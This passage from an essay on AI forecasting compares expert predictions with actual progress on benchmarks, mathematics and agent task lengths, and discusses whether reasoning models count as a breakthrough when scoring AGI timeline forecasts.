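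In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Four months later, general reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad while writing in ordinary prose. In another 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to the review of AGI forecasting. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved one about 14 years before that date.

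Numerical forecasts have also been too low in several cases. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But this was only five problems out of 15, and a reader commented that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The 2026 panel expected agents to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had finished.

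Optimists have more often been wrong about dates. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk promised full self-driving within about a year. The same commenter complains that Amodei said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still giving the same estimate 20 months later.

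In 2023 Amodei described a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and today's chatbots arguably meet that standard. His one-year prediction about software developers is easier to score because it ends in January 2027. It will almost certainly prove wrong, since OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's October estimates. His prediction of Nobel-level research has another year to run and looks much more likely to come true, at least in mathematics.

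These examples suggest that AI has tended to master well-defined tests sooner than sceptics expected and to take over whole jobs later than optimists promised. But they are a small selection of memorable cases, and one organised exercise had different results. People who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Half of them expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who worry about the consequences. Their accuracy over one year makes them worth listening to, but it doesn't test a forecast for 2030, and nobody has a track record at predicting AGI itself.

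### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

The score also depends on whether we classify reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, as an extension or a breakthrough. They look like an extension because they start from an ordinary pretrained language model and add RL, which is decades old, and because prompts that ask a model to write out its steps were already common by 2022. But they also look like a breakthrough, since they quickly solved problems on which years of larger pretraining runs had made little progress, such as the first ARC-AGI puzzles, and making RL work this well on language models took years of research.

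A 2023 prediction that scaling language models would not lead to strong reasoning was wrong if reasoning models count as an extension of those models. If they count as a breakthrough, it was right, and the field made that breakthrough within about a year. LeCun's statement in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" won't produce human-level AI is open to the same dispute. He could accept that a future model is AGI and still say that its RL, tools or memory went beyond scaling.

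Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by using one standard throughout for what counts as an advance. Under a generous standard, AGI might need four more advances, each arriving at a rate of 0.5 a year. Under a strict one, it might need a single large advance that arrives at 0.25 a year. The chance of having everything within five years is almost the same, 71.0% and 71.3%. A forecaster who mixes the standards gets a mistaken estimate, either 25.9% for four advances at the slow rate or 91.8% for a single advance at the fast rate.
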